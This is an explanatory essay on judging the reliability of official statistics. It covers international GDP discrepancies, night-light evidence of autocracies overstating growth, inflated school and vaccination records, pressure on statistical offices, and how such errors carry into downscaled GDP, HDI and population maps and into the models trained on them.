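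Jerven tried to find the original data behind the African growth rates. The World Bank's data group said only a handful of its staff had access to them, and later pointed him to the United Nations database, whose documentation listed the World Bank as the source of some figures. The Penn World Tables also cited the UN as their source. For years before 1970, the compilers had extended an older edition of the tables, and before a certain edition they had "lost the track of the original source". Since 2014 the World Bank has archived old versions of its main database, so analysts can at least see when a figure changed.

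The UN Economic Commission for Africa's *Comparability of Africa's GDP Statistics Among National and International Outlets* (2026) compares nominal GDP in national currency, as published by national statistical offices, with the figures of the World Bank, the IMF and the UN Statistics Division. It covers 54 countries from 2010 to 2024. The World Bank's figure differed from the national one by at least 3% in 30.2% of comparisons, and the UN's did in 36.9%. National figures were available for only 542 of the 810 country-years, and the differences in the rest may be larger or smaller.

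Nine countries, including Nigeria, Uganda and South Sudan, had such gaps in more than half of all possible comparisons. Their average gap was 52.6%, but some of it probably reflects mismatched units. When UNECA multiplied out Sierra Leone's figures in one of its checks, it got an average mismatch of $6,293 billion, which is far too large for the country's economy. UNECA treats this as a sign of incompatible data, such as a wrong currency unit or exchange rate.

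Conversion to dollars creates further differences, because organisations choose different exchange rates and may treat fiscal years differently. From 2010 to 2018, the IMF's dollar GDP for Nigeria was higher than both the World Bank's and the UN's. UNECA puts the average gap at 23.1% of the midpoint between the higher and lower figures, so the higher one is about 1.26 times the lower. A debt equal to 40% of the IMF's figure would be about 50% of the lower one. For South Sudan in 2017, one published dollar GDP figure was twice another.

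UNECA could not tell how many of the gaps come from different vintages, because it compared one version of each database without a full record of release dates, and some of the IMF's recent values are estimates rather than final figures. A gap is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not show which database is wrong.

For work on a single country, UNECA recommends starting from the statistics office's own publication if it is current and well documented. For comparisons between countries, it recommends using one international database throughout, because mixing sources can create differences that don't exist in the economies. A gap of more than 3% should be checked against the latest national release and its notes on rebasing.

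UNECA also asks analysts to record who produced each figure, which database it came from, its reference year, its release and retrieval dates, and whether it is provisional, revised, final or projected. An AI system that retrieves figures can store the same details with each one, so a reviewer can tell a first estimate from a revised one.

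## Judging whether politics has shaped a figure

A figure's release date and source show which office produced it, but not whether anyone had a reason to change it. Officials who alter figures rarely leave public proof. *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* (Chan, Frey and colleagues, 2019) recounts an exception, the Soviet census of 1937. Stalin claimed a population of 168 million, but the census counted 162 million. He had census officials arrested and either shot or sent to Siberia, and a second census in 1939 reported 171 million.

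Analysts today usually have weaker evidence, namely that a figure disagrees with a source the government doesn't control and the gap favours the government. Poor measurement can produce the same gap, so the main task is to work out whether politics or poor measurement caused it.

### Comparing reported growth with night lights

*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares the GDP that governments report with the light that satellites record at night, for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. Places grow brighter as their economies grow, and governments can't easily alter the satellite readings. The processed images give each area of about a square kilometre a brightness from 0 to 63, which Martinez averaged for each country and year. Martinez measured autocracy using ratings of political rights and civil liberties from Freedom House, a US organisation.

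In its basic form, the regression is:

ln(GDP) = b × ln(lights) + c × autocracy + d × (autocracy × ln(lights)) + country term + year term

The country term removes permanent differences, such as one country being richer and brighter than another throughout the period. The year term removes anything that affects all countries equally in a given year, such as a change of satellite. Because GDP and lights are in logarithms, b is an elasticity, the percentage by which reported GDP rises when lights grow by 1% in a country with an autocracy score of zero. In an autocracy the elasticity is b + d × autocracy. If d is above zero, the same growth in lights goes with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies.

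To estimate the exaggeration from this, Martinez assumes that if all governments reported honestly, lights would follow GDP the same way under every regime type. Suppose a 10% rise in lights goes with reported growth of 3% in democracies and 4.05% in autocracies. (These numbers are invented, but their ratio is the one Martinez found.) Under the assumption, the autocracies' true growth was also 3%, so they overstated it by 35%. A summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago gives the example of an autocracy reporting true growth of 2% as 2.7%.

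An error of 0.7 points is small in a single year, but it accumulates because it is a bias. After 20 years of growth at 2%, an economy is 1.49 times its original size. At 2.7% it would be 1.70 times, so reported GDP would be about 15% too high. The error is larger when growth is faster. A country that truly grew by 6% a year would report 8.1%, and after 20 years its reported GDP would be 48% too high.

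In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (2022), Martinez said that only five of the 20 fastest-growing economies between 1992 and 2013 were democracies according to official figures, compared with ten after adjustment. But the 35% is an average, and it is a poor correction for any one year. Applied literally, it would mean that an autocracy reports a true fall of 2% as a fall of 2.7%, when no government would want to exaggerate a decline.

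A steeper link between lights and GDP doesn't prove manipulation, so Martinez also looked for patterns that manipulation should produce. Martinez's working paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, first released in 2017, describes many of them. The April 2018 version covers 179 countries up to 2008 and estimates that the most autocratic regimes inflate growth by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3, somewhat less than the later estimate.

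The gap between autocracies and democracies was larger in years when lights grew slowly and in the year before an election, when governments may have had more incentive to overstate growth. Foreign aid provides a more specific test, because countries that pass an income threshold lose grants and cheap loans from the World Bank's International Development Association. Among initially eligible countries, the gap appeared only after they passed the threshold and no longer had this reason to look poor.

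The gap was also larger in countries without an elected legislature or a constitutional court to check the government. It was absent in countries that subscribe to the IMF's Special Data Dissemination Standard, a set of rules on data quality and availability for governments that want to borrow on international markets. Governments choose whether to subscribe, however, so those that falsify their figures may stay out. Public ratings of corruption and transparency did not explain the gap. It remained in later releases of the data, so an analyst can't remove this kind of error by waiting for revised figures.

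The components of GDP give the most useful clue. Martinez found the gap in investment and government spending, but not in private consumption, exports or imports. Household surveys provide a check on consumption, and trading partners keep their own records of exports and imports, but only the government knows what it spent on a road.

### Other explanations for the gap

Autocracies might report more growth than democracies for the same change in lights without lying, if their growth came mainly from industries that emit little light. Martinez controlled for changes in the mix of industries, the composition of GDP, urbanisation and access to electricity, and the gap remained. Such controls only cover what someone has measured. Public investment is a particular difficulty because GDP counts it at cost. A government that really spends heavily on dams and barracks raises GDP by the full amount,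 even if the projects add little light and little value, so it could produce the same pattern without falsifying its accounts.

The satellite data have faults too. The brightness scale stops at 63, so a city centre that has reached the maximum appears no brighter as it grows. Light also spills into neighbouring areas, which matters more for comparing towns than countries. A new satellite system has since replaced the one that recorded these images. Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues correct for all three problems in *Illuminating the Global South* (2025). Martinez allowed for the maximum and for changes of satellite within the old system, and the result held up.

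A more serious objection is that the link between lights and GDP differs from country to country because of factors such as latitude, cloud cover and electricity habits. If several autocracies happen to have a steep link, that steepness can look like exaggeration in Martinez's regression. Chan and colleagues therefore estimated a separate link for each of 132 countries, using data from 1992 to 2008. They counted growth as misreporting only if the country's own link didn't explain it and it rose or fell with a political characteristic. They describe their estimates as "markedly more conservative" than Martinez's.

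But this method can miss manipulation. If a government multiplies its growth by 1.35 every year, its own link becomes 1.35 times as steep, and the method treats the exaggeration as a national characteristic. It can detect only exaggeration that changes over time. Martinez's estimate may therefore be too high, and Chan and colleagues' estimate is probably too low.

The choice also made little difference to their results. With one common link, the countries with the most accountable governments reported growth 2.1 percentage points lower, given their lights, than the least accountable ones. With separate links, the gap was 1.9 points. The gap nearly vanished when the regression also included corruption, civil service quality and government stability, so a country's accountability rating may partly reflect these factors.

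Chan and colleagues also suspect democracies of overstating growth. They found that reported growth exceeded the growth implied by night-time lights before governments became more popular, and that each 1% of overstatement preceded a rise of about 0.5% in the share of people who intended to vote for the incumbent. The voting result rests on only 89 observations, and it could arise without manipulation. Voters reward real growth, and lights miss much of it, so part of the apparent overstatement may have been real growth that the satellites didn't detect.

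### The case for trusting developing countries' growth figures

Angrist, Goldberg and Jolliffe (2021), in *Why Is Growth in Developing Countries So Hard to Measure?*, compared growth rates from national accounts, household surveys and satellite data. They found no support for the view that poorer countries measure growth less accurately on average than rich ones, or manipulate it more. Goldberg, a former chief economist of the World Bank, wrote in *Averting statistical tragedies*, a 2021 article in The Jordan Times, that average growth rates from the three sources typically differed by about 1.5 percentage points or less.

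Random error in the estimates is larger in developing countries, because their statistical offices have fewer staff, older data and methods, and more farming and informal work to measure. A few countries will therefore have very large errors even if the average is right, and the resulting scandals make people distrust all the other countries' figures. Rich countries' economies are also hard to measure, because they are complex and change quickly.

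The evidence includes a database that the three economists built from IMF and World Bank audits of 83 countries. The audits record, for example, whether a statistics office discloses which officials see its figures before release. Goldberg reports no sign that low-income countries systematically manipulate their accounts for political reasons. Middle-income countries looked more problematic, perhaps because manipulation requires some statistical skill. The audits check an office's rules and practices, though, and officials may still alter a figure in an office with good rules.

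Weak capacity also explains part of the mismatch between GDP growth and growth in lights. Across 164 countries, differences in the growth of lights between 1992 and 2012 account for 30% of the differences in GDP growth. Adding statistical capacity, price data and the share of agriculture raises this to 42%. Nigeria and Rwanda are then no longer outliers, but China and Liberia still are. In a group of 60 countries, also adjusting for the audit results leaves no outliers. But this group excludes China, whose growth figures economists have disputed most, because the audits have no integrity rating for it.

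These findings conflict with Martinez's less than they seem to. Angrist and colleagues group countries by income, while Martinez groups them by political system, and the groupings differ because some democracies are poor and some autocracies are rich. An exaggeration of 0.7 points is also well within a typical gap of 1.5. Comparing correlations wouldn't reveal the exaggeration either, because multiplying all of a country's growth rates by 1.35 doesn't change their correlation with lights.

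An analyst can use night lights to check a decade of reported GDP growth, but not a single year's. Within a typical country, the correlation between yearly growth in GDP and yearly growth in lights is close to zero. The averages range from −0.02 to 0.09 across income groups, and the lowest is for rich countries.

Further evidence could separate politics from poor measurement:

- Errors from weak capacity should fall on both sides and shrink when an office gets better surveys. Political exaggeration should lean upward and survive the new surveys, especially in government spending.
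- A change of regime should matter. If a country's reported growth moves closer to its lights after it becomes a democracy, while its statistical office works with the same staff and surveys, politics is the likelier cause. If nothing changes, the steep link is probably a feature of that economy.
- A lights-based measure should detect known cases. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025), which measures GDP manipulation in Chinese cities with night lights, includes a check of its measure against documented falsification.
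- Archives can show who gave the order. Chan and colleagues cite research on East Germany, where a senior Communist Party official directly ordered staff to falsify data on foreign trade, construction and crime.

The East German case also limits what can be proved from the components, because the party falsified trade figures even though trading partners had their own records.

On present evidence, autocracies as a group probably overstate their growth, by an amount that nobody knows precisely. That justifies a closer look at an autocracy's figures, but not dividing them all by 1.35. For a poor country with no sign of political interference, the better assumption is a wide margin of error in both directions. (Researchers also combine lights with official GDP to improve an estimate, which is a separate use of the same data.)

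### When schools and clinics report their own results

Administrative data pose a more ordinary problem, because the people who report results often gain from good ones. In *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, Sandefur and Glassman (2015) compared such records with independent household surveys in Africa. *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, their blog post for the Center for Global Development, reports that in 46 surveys from 21 countries, school enrolment rose by 3.1 percentage points more in the administrative records than in the surveys. This made the increase look about a third larger. They found no such bias outside Africa.

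School funding explains much of the gap between administrative and survey enrolment. When parents paid fees, a head teacher gained nothing from reporting extra pupils to the ministry. Several governments then abolished fees and paid schools a grant for each pupil. If the grant is $10, a school with 400 pupils that reports 440 receives an extra $400, and a ministry that never visits the school won't notice. Before the reforms, administrative enrolment was 2.4 points above the survey figure. Afterwards the gap grew by roughly ten points, and Kenya and Rwanda were among the worst cases. Some of this may be honest, because free schooling also attracts children who register and soon stop coming, and a school's register may still list them when a survey finds them at home.

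A donor can create the same incentive. In 2000 the GAVI Alliance, which finances vaccines in poor countries, began offering governments a fixed payment for each additional child who received the third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP3). The payments depended on the governments' own records. Sandefur and Glassman estimate that this policy led to a 5% overestimate of DTP3 coverage across 41 African countries.

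The total gap between records and surveys is much larger than that. According to IHME, a health research institute at the University of Washington, official figures showed global DTP3 coverage rising from 81% to 90% after GAVI's launch, while surveys showed a rise from 69% to 74%. The gap grew from 12 to 16 points, so three quarters of it existed before the payments could have had any effect.

Later data also weaken the case against the payments. In 71 country surveys, administrative records overstated coverage by a median of 26% to 30% for each of five vaccines, including DTP3. The result was similar whether or not countries could receive GAVI money. Staff who exaggerate the count for one vaccine may exaggerate the others too, but population projections that are too low would also inflate all five rates.

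The gap between official figures and surveys can be very large, whatever its cause. Ethiopia's health facilities have reported DTP3 coverage above 95% since 2015. *Estimation of Ethiopia's immunization coverage* (Pond, Bekele and colleagues, 2021) compares this with surveys that found 53% in 2016 and 61% in 2019. A planner who relied on the facilities' figures would expect fewer than one child in 20 to lack the third dose, while the 2019 survey implies that about four in ten did. Surveys also have errors, since parents forget doses and lose vaccination cards, but these are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points.

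Sandefur and Glassman also distinguish between governments that misreported vaccination figures to donors and governments that were themselves misled by their own schools, so that a minister could quote a false enrolment rate in good faith. Errors can build up with each level a report passes through. If officials at each of four levels add 10%, the total ends up 46% too high. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials who feared Mao's demands invented harvests, and their superiors exaggerated them further. According to Chan and colleagues, reported grain output for 1958 was 50% above actual production. The government exported rice based on these reports, and around 30 million people died in the famine that followed.

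The incentive can be promotion instead of payment. An official whose career depends on local growth has a reason to overstate it, and Martinez's working paper cites evidence that Chinese provincial officials do exaggerate the growth they report to the national government. These incentives persist, and a later Center for Global Development post on governments' vaccination figures found little evidence that the data had improved overall in recent years.

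### Pressure on statistical offices

On 1 August 2025, President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Earlier that day, the bureau had lowered its estimates of job growth in May and June by a combined 258,000. Trump called the numbers rigged but gave no evidence. The bureau routinely revises its totals because some employers answer its survey late. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, called the dismissal groundless. Trump likewise based his complaint about the GDP revision of November 2026 on the size of the change.

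McEntarfer's dismissal is clear evidence of pressure, but it doesn't show that any US jobs figure was false, before or after it. It did change the incentive, because her successors know that publishing bad news can get them dismissed. Outsiders can still check the figures. Once a year the bureau corrects its job totals using unemployment insurance records, which employers file with state governments, and the payroll company ADP publishes a private estimate. A falsified national series would drift away from both.

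Statistical offices can also decline without political interference. MIT Sloan's *What happens when US economic data becomes unreliable* (2026) describes work by the economists Alberto Cavallo and Roberto Rigobon, who see political interference, shrinking budgets and falling response rates as threats to US data. When fewer households and companies respond, those that do may not be typical, so the figures can become biased even if every official is honest. Cavallo and Rigobon think private data can supplement official statistics but not fully replace them.

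Proving falsification requires stronger evidence than this. In Greece's case, the European Union's statistical office stated in 2010 that the country had wrongly produced its public finance figures, and its director general said the falsification was deliberate. Political pressure continued after the correction, when Greek prosecutors pursued Andreas Georgiou, who had taken over Greece's statistical office and revised the deficit upward, accusing him of reporting figures that were too high.

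In Argentina, private analysts were already disputing official inflation by 2007, and the evidence came from comparing official figures with independent ones. In 2011 the statistical office put inflation at around 10%, while independent sources found at least 25%. Cavallo had collected prices from online retailers, which gave outsiders a measure the government couldn't control. A gap that large, lasting for years and always favouring the government, is hard to explain by sampling error.

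The IMF's staff sometimes replace official figures without accusing anyone of manipulation. Gogoberishvili and Bayar explain in *Reassessing GDP Growth in Countries with Statistical Shortcomings* that staff usually do this with forecasting methods, and that serious shortcomings in national accounts often show up as overestimated growth. For Turkmenistan, staff instead built GDP from the bottom up, estimating each type of expenditure from the limited data available. This gives an analyst a second figure that doesn't simply adjust the official growth rate. It is good evidence that the official series is unreliable, but it doesn't show whether the cause was politics or a lack of data.

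### A checklist for a suspect figure

1. Who gains from a higher or lower number? Ask this at every level, from the clinic or district up to the ministry, and look for payments, promotions, votes and loans. The gain isn't always from good news, since a government that wants aid may prefer to look poor. Find the date on which the incentive began and check whether the series changes there.

2. Who outside the government can check it? Trading partners can check exports, and online prices can check inflation, but hardly anyone can check public investment. Find out whether the office announces release dates in advance and discloses who sees the figures early. Look in the IMF's country report for staff estimates in place of official ones.

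3. Which independent series disagree, in which direction and for how long? Compare administrative data with household surveys, and GDP growth with lights over a decade or more. Make sure that the second series doesn't borrow from the first. Then rule out ordinary causes such as an old population projection, a different definition or a late revision. Several independent series that differ in the same direction for years are much stronger evidence than one gap in one year.

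4. What has anyone actually shown? Call a figure falsified only if an audit, a document or an admission supports it. If the evidence is a persistent gap, report the gap and give both numbers. If there is only pressure on the office, say so and keep using the figure, but compare each new release with the independent series.

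## How errors in the figures pass into trained models

Analysts often use doubtful figures because nothing better exists, and many of these figures end up in predictive models. The effect of an error depends on how the model uses the figure. An error in an input distorts the estimated effects, and a bias in the training target reappears in the predictions. Imputed values can make a relationship look stronger than it is. When a model divides a national total among small areas, any error in the total affects the estimate for every area.

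The worked examples use invented numbers and a simple regression, which fits a straight line through the data. Decision trees and neural networks fit more complicated shapes, but they also learn the average outcome for given inputs, so the same errors affect them.

### Random error in an input

Suppose a finance ministry trains a model on many countries to predict tax revenue, and each extra point of actual economic growth adds one point to revenue growth. The ministry has only published growth rates, which contain random error. A country that reports 9% growth probably had a boom, but the figure is probably also too high, so its revenue grows by less than 9% growth would suggest. A country that reports a deep recession probably did a little better than that, so its revenue falls by less than the reported figure would suggest. Both kinds of country flatten the fitted line, and the model underestimates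 the effect of growth on revenue, which statisticians call attenuation.

Its size depends on the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

estimated effect = true effect × variance of true growth ÷ (variance of true growth + variance of the error)

If true growth rates have a standard deviation of 3 points and the errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the estimate of a true effect of 1.0 shrinks to 9 ÷ (9 + 4) = 0.69. Adding more countries narrows the margin of error around 0.69 but doesn't bring the estimate closer to 1.0.

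Errors in one input can shift part of its estimated effect onto other inputs correlated with it. Suppose the ministry adds growth in electricity use to its model. This has the same spread as true economic growth and a correlation of 0.8 with it, but no effect of its own on revenue. A regression on both inputs gives measured economic growth an effect of 0.45 and electricity an effect of 0.44. Someone reading the model would conclude that the two matter about equally.

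The shrunken effect of 0.69 is right for forecasting if next year's growth figure is as noisy as the figures in the training data. But if the ministry uses the model to assess a reform that adds a point of actual growth, the model will predict only 0.69 points of extra revenue growth, when the true gain is a full point. The model will also be wrong when it is used in countries with worse data. If it was trained on countries where errors in the growth figures have a standard deviation of 1 point, its estimated effect is 0.9. In a country where those errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, the right effect would be 0.5, so the model's predictions move almost twice as much as they should with each reported change in growth.

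The formula assumes that the error is unrelated to the true value. If governments overstate growth by a constant proportion, as Martinez estimated for autocracies, the estimated effect shrinks because each reported point represents less than a point of real growth. With a 35% overstatement everywhere, it represents only 0.74 of a point. When gaps are filled with a regional average, the true values scatter around the published figure, which makes the estimate less precise but doesn't shrink it.

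### Random error and bias in the target

When a model predicts growth from investment, export prices and other inputs, random error in the growth figures doesn't flatten the fitted line, because for any given inputs the figures that are too high cancel, on average, those that are too low.

Random error in published growth figures makes the estimates of a model trained on them less precise. If true growth typically differs from the model's predictions by 1.5 points and the published figures add random error of 2 points, published growth typically differs from the predictions by about 2.5 points (the square root of 1.5² + 2²). The model then needs nearly three times as many observations to estimate effects as precisely as it would with accurate figures. It also appears less accurate than it is when tested against published growth, because its typical error is 2.5 points instead of the 1.5 points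 by which it misses true growth. A flexible model trained on little data may also fit the random error.

Systematic bias in reported figures doesn't cancel out when a model is trained on them. If a set of democracies and autocracies all truly grow by 3% a year, but the autocracies report 4.05%, a model with regime type among its inputs will learn that autocracy adds 1.05 points of growth. If an analyst then uses the model to simulate a transition to democracy, it will predict a slowdown of 1.05 points that is entirely due to more honest reporting.

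Removing regime type from the inputs doesn't solve this, because other inputs carry the same information. Suppose 80% of oil exporters are autocracies, compared with 30% of other countries. The model will then predict about half a point of extra growth for oil exporters (0.5 × 1.05). Keeping regime type in the model at least lets an analyst see the error and question it.

### Imputed values and circular evidence

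The World Bank extrapolated poverty rates from economic growth and missed Nigeria's 2022 rate by seven percentage points. A separate problem is that a model trained on extrapolated rates learns the extrapolation rule.

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate how much growth reduces poverty and has data for 100 countries. In 40 of them, surveys measured the change in poverty. Among these, each extra 10% of GDP per person goes with a 2-point fall in the poverty rate, and growth explains 30% of the differences between countries. For the other 60, the database extrapolated poverty from GDP, assuming a 5-point fall for each 10% of growth. (The World Bank's extrapolation for Ethiopia implies a similar effect.) If growth averages zero and has the same spread in both groups, a model trained on all 100 countries will find a fall of 3.8 points, and growth will seem to explain 71% of the differences.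 The relationship will look almost twice as large as in the measured data and far more reliable, even though the extra 60 countries add no evidence about poverty, because their poverty figures were calculated from GDP using an assumed relationship.

Gaps in GDP series create the same problem. Kummu, Kosonen and Masoumzadeh Sayyar (2025), in *Downscaled gridded global dataset for gross domestic product (GDP) per capita PPP*, combined World Bank, IMF and CIA figures for 237 countries and territories and then filled in the missing years. When a country's series stopped early, they identified the seven countries with complete data whose GDP had moved most similarly, and continued the series using the path of the geographically closest one. For countries with fewer than five data points, they scaled the path of the nearest country. This is a sensible way to complete a map, but a researcher who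 uses the completed series to study whether growth spreads across borders will find neighbours' GDP moving together partly because the method fills gaps with nearby countries' GDP paths.

Health research has long used data series whose gaps have been filled with estimates. *Developing a comprehensive time series of GDP per capita for 210 countries* (James, Gubbins and colleagues, 2012) used several stages of regression models to fill gaps in seven GDP sources from 1950 to 2015. The paper came out in July 2012, so the figures for the last years had to be projections. A model that uses this series to link income to mortality learns partly from regression output, and a file of 210 complete rows does not show which values were estimated.

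Errors may also affect research on whether large cities produce more per person than small ones, a long-standing question in economics. *Association between population distribution and urban GDP scaling* (2021) takes each city's GDP from a map that Kummu, Taka and Guillaume (2018), in *Gridded global datasets for Gross Domestic Product and Human Development Index*, built by combining provincial GDP per person with a population map. Every place within a province has the same GDP per person in that map, so a city of a million people has exactly ten times the GDP of a city of 100,000, whatever their real output. The data can show larger cities producing more per person only where those cities lie in richer provinces, so part of the link between population and GDP comes from how the map was made.

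### Maps of GDP and human development

Governments publish GDP for the whole country and sometimes for provinces, but planners who estimate flood losses or choose sites for clinics need figures for much smaller areas. Researchers produce these by downscaling, or using a model to divide a published total among small areas.

Rossi-Hansberg and Zhang (2025), in *Local GDP Estimates Around the World*, estimate local GDP with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They cover the world with a grid whose smallest cells are a quarter of a degree wide, about 28 kilometres at the equator. For each cell they calculate its share of the country's population, night lights, urban land, carbon emissions and other inputs. From 48 countries with regional GDP data, the model learns how these shares relate to a cell's share of GDP, then predicts GDP shares everywhere else. They use the predicted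 shares to divide official national GDP among the cells. In nine large countries, including China, India and Brazil, they divide provincial totals instead.

If a country's published GDP is 100 and the true value is 140, a cell with 2% of the economy gets 2.0 instead of 2.8, and more satellite data can't correct the error. Nigeria's latest rebasing would likewise have raised the 2019 estimate for every Nigerian cell by 41.7%. The shares may also be wrong, because the model was trained mostly on countries that measure regional output well. Kenya and Mozambique are the only African countries in the training data.

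Some inputs also started as national figures. The emissions data come from a database that divides national emissions among cells according to the location of factories, roads and shipping routes. Rossi-Hansberg and Zhang found that leaving these data out hardly changes the estimated levels of GDP but makes growth rates less accurate. They also rescaled their population map to match IMF and World Bank totals.

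Other recent GDP maps share this design. Kummu and colleagues estimated GDP per person for 43,501 municipalities or similar districts, using provincial data from 89 countries and inputs such as urbanisation and travel time to the nearest city, then rescaled the results to match national GDP. *Reproducibility package for Fine-Scale Spatial Disaggregation Of Statistical Data* (Lee, Blankespoor and Newhouse, 2026) describes a World Bank model that divides GDP among small hexagons. It uses a graph neural network, which learns from each hexagon's neighbours as well as from the hexagon itself. It also rescales its results to the Bank's GDP figures, using IMF data to fill gaps in the national accounts.

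The same issue arises with the Human Development Index (HDI), a broader measure that combines income, education and life expectancy into a number between 0 and 1. The UN publishes it only for whole countries. In *Global high-resolution estimates of the UN Human Development Index* (2026), Sherman, Proctor and colleagues started from other researchers' estimates for 1,739 provinces. They summarised the colours and textures in satellite images as about 4,000 numbers per square kilometre, added night lights, and trained a linear model to predict how far each province lies above or below its country's average. Because the model is linear, the same weights work for areas of any size. They applied the model to 61,530 municipalities and 819,309 grid cells, then shifted the results so that each province's average matched its original estimate.

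The model explains 96% of the differences between the world's provinces when each country's known average is added back. Without that average, it explains 52% of the differences within countries. Most of the headline 96% comes from national figures that the researchers already had.

The map was made to show differences within provinces, but Sherman and colleagues could compare those estimates with municipal figures in only three countries. The model explained 53% of these differences in Indonesia, 29% in Mexico and 20% in Brazil. The Mexican and Brazilian figures date from 2010 and the images from 2019, so part of the mismatch may be real change. In Mexico, the estimates also vary only about half as much as the census figures, so the map makes poor municipalities look better off than they are and rich ones worse off.

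Even so, the map can be useful. Sherman and colleagues simulated a Mexican programme for the tenth of the population with the lowest HDI. Targeting whole provinces reached 32.3% of the intended people, and targeting municipalities with the new estimates reached 43.7%. The simulation relies on an assumption about how much HDI varies within each municipality, but the improvement held under other assumptions. But if a province's HDI figure is 0.05 too high, its municipal estimates will be 0.05 too high on average, and the programme may pass over the whole province.

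*TerraNova* (2026) tests a general-purpose model of environmental and social data by training it on country averages of tree cover and three measures of vegetation, then having it reconstruct the pattern within each country. Satellites observe these variables everywhere, so the reconstructions can be checked. The median correlation with the real pattern was only 0.30 to 0.40 across about 150 countries, although the correlation was positive in more than nine out of ten. The paper presents these reconstructions as something the method makes possible, "not as a validated product", and warns that for data such as governance scores a local value may not mean anything.

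### Where population maps put rural people

All these maps of GDP and HDI use a population map, and population maps are built the same way. Their producers divide district census counts among cells a kilometre wide or less, often using satellite images of buildings and lights.

Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, tested five population maps without a census, using government records of how many people were moved to make way for large dams. For 307 reservoirs in 35 countries, they added up the people each map showed inside the reservoir's outline five to nine years before the dam was completed. They raised these totals by 23% because the outlines tend to be too small. The totals still fell short of the resettlement counts by 53% for WorldPop, 65% for GWP, 67% for GRUMP, 68% for LandScan and 84% for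 GHS-POP.

Press reports turned this into a claim that billions of people were uncounted, and other researchers objected. Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026) point out in *Billions uncounted?* that some villagers leave long before a dam is finished, so a map that shows few people ten years before completion may be right. One of the three German valleys had only about 13 residents, so even a small miscount there produces a large percentage error. China accounts for 203 of the 307 areas. Without China, GRUMP's gap shrinks from 66.9% to 12.2%, while WorldPop's grows from 53.4% to 71.2%. Láng-Ritter and colleagues had described the results without China as very similar, which is true of the five maps together but not of each one.

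The main objection is that the maps put rural people in the wrong place without losing them. Suppose a census counts 10,000 people in a district, 7,000 in its town and 3,000 in hamlets under trees. If satellites detect few of the hamlets, the map may put 9,000 people in the town and 1,000 in the hamlets. The hamlets are then undercounted by 67%, but the district total still matches the census. *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation*, a statement from WorldPop, which makes one of the five maps, adds that the models assume lakes never change, and estimates that reservoirs affect only 1.2% to 1.9% of the world's rural population. It also reports that differences between the maps largely disappear once the comparison extends five kilometres beyond the reservoirs. The maps should agree over larger areas if they start from similar census counts, so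 their agreement doesn't show that the counts are right.

Aalto University's *Significant proportion of world's rural population missing from global estimates, says study* now carries a note in which the dam study's researchers accept that people missing from the right place on the maps may still have been counted. The dam data are therefore weak evidence that censuses miss billions of people, but better evidence that the maps can be badly wrong for particular valleys, as the critics' own explanation implies. The maps may also have improved since 2010, the last year the study covers. WorldPop's gap had already fallen from about 80% for 2000 to 32% for 2010.

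Errors in where a map places people can distort a model on their own. Kummu and colleagues multiply GDP per person by GHS-POP, the population map with the largest gap. If a valley has 1,000 residents and the map shows 160, its GDP at $2,000 per person comes out at $320,000 instead of $2 million, and a flood model that uses this figure will underestimate losses by the same 84%. An earlier GDP map, Wang and Sun's *Global gridded GDP data set consistent with the shared socioeconomic pathways* (2022), assigns zero GDP to places with no lights and no recorded people, which would include a village without electricity that the population data miss.

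The HDI map uses GHS-POP to weight the satellite data and decide which cells are inhabited. When Sherman and colleagues weight by land area instead, the share of within-country differences that the model explains falls from 52% to 24%. The World Bank's map relies on WorldPop's population estimates, according to WorldPop's *Mapping the World in Greater Detail*, and Rossi-Hansberg and Zhang use LandScan.

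### Why held-out tests miss shared error

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, a part of the dataset not used for training. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its examples, but it can't reveal an error that both parts of the data share.

If every published value in a dataset is 2 points too high, a model trained on it learns to predict values that are 2 points too high. The held-out values are also 2 points too high, so testing the model against them does not reveal the bias. If the test shows a typical error of 1 point, the typical error against the true values is about 2.2 points (the square root of 1² + 2²).

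The test can also favour the worse model. In the example with democracies and autocracies, a model that correctly predicts 3% growth for an autocracy has an error of 1.05 percentage points against the published 4.05%. A model that has learned the exaggeration predicts 4.05% and scores perfectly, so a developer who picks the model with the lowest error will choose it.

A stricter split between training and test data prevents memorisation from inflating the test result, but it doesn't reveal errors that both sets share. Kummu and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of the observations from each world region to training and the rest to testing. Each observation was one province in one year, so the same province could be in both sets. Since a province's share of the economy changes slowly, their test result of 80% of variation explained partly reflects memorisation of provinces. Sherman and colleagues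 prevented this by splitting the data by country and setting 35 countries aside until the end. But the HDI values for those 35 countries came from the same provincial database as the rest, so any error in how that database estimates HDI was in both sets.

Rossi-Hansberg and Zhang left China out of training and compared the model's estimates with official GDP for cities in seven provinces. This is a demanding test of whether the model can work in a new country, but it does not test the accuracy of China's figures, because the model starts from official provincial totals and the comparison uses official city totals. If local officials inflate both, the estimates will still appear to match well.

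Checks against the total are even less informative. Kummu and colleagues added their municipal estimates up to the national level and found a correlation of exactly 1 with reported GDP, because they had rescaled the estimates to match it. They present the result as a check that the rescaling worked. Lee and colleagues likewise report that their estimates are consistent with known totals. Neither result is evidence that the totals or the local values are right.

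Only comparison with a source that has different errors can reveal a shared error, as the resettlement counts did for population maps. Such sources are scarcest where they would be most useful. Kummu and colleagues could check their municipal estimates against separate data in only two countries, Belgium and Croatia, where the correlation across 43 areas was 0.88. They note that very little regional GDP data exists for Africa.

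### Signs of shared error

Without an independent source, an analyst can still look for traces of shared error in the data and in the model's results.

Unusually smooth figures are a sign of imputation, because measured series fluctuate when harvests fail or factories close. In the dataset from Kummu and colleagues, a province's share of the economy moves in a straight line between two reported years and stays fixed after the last one. From then on, GDP per person grows at the same rate in every province of the country. An analyst can look for identical growth rates, or compare the year-to-year swings with those of a similar country that has regular surveys. Model predictions naturally vary less than real outcomes, as the Mexican HDI estimates do, so smoothness is less suspicious in a model's output than in data presented as measured.

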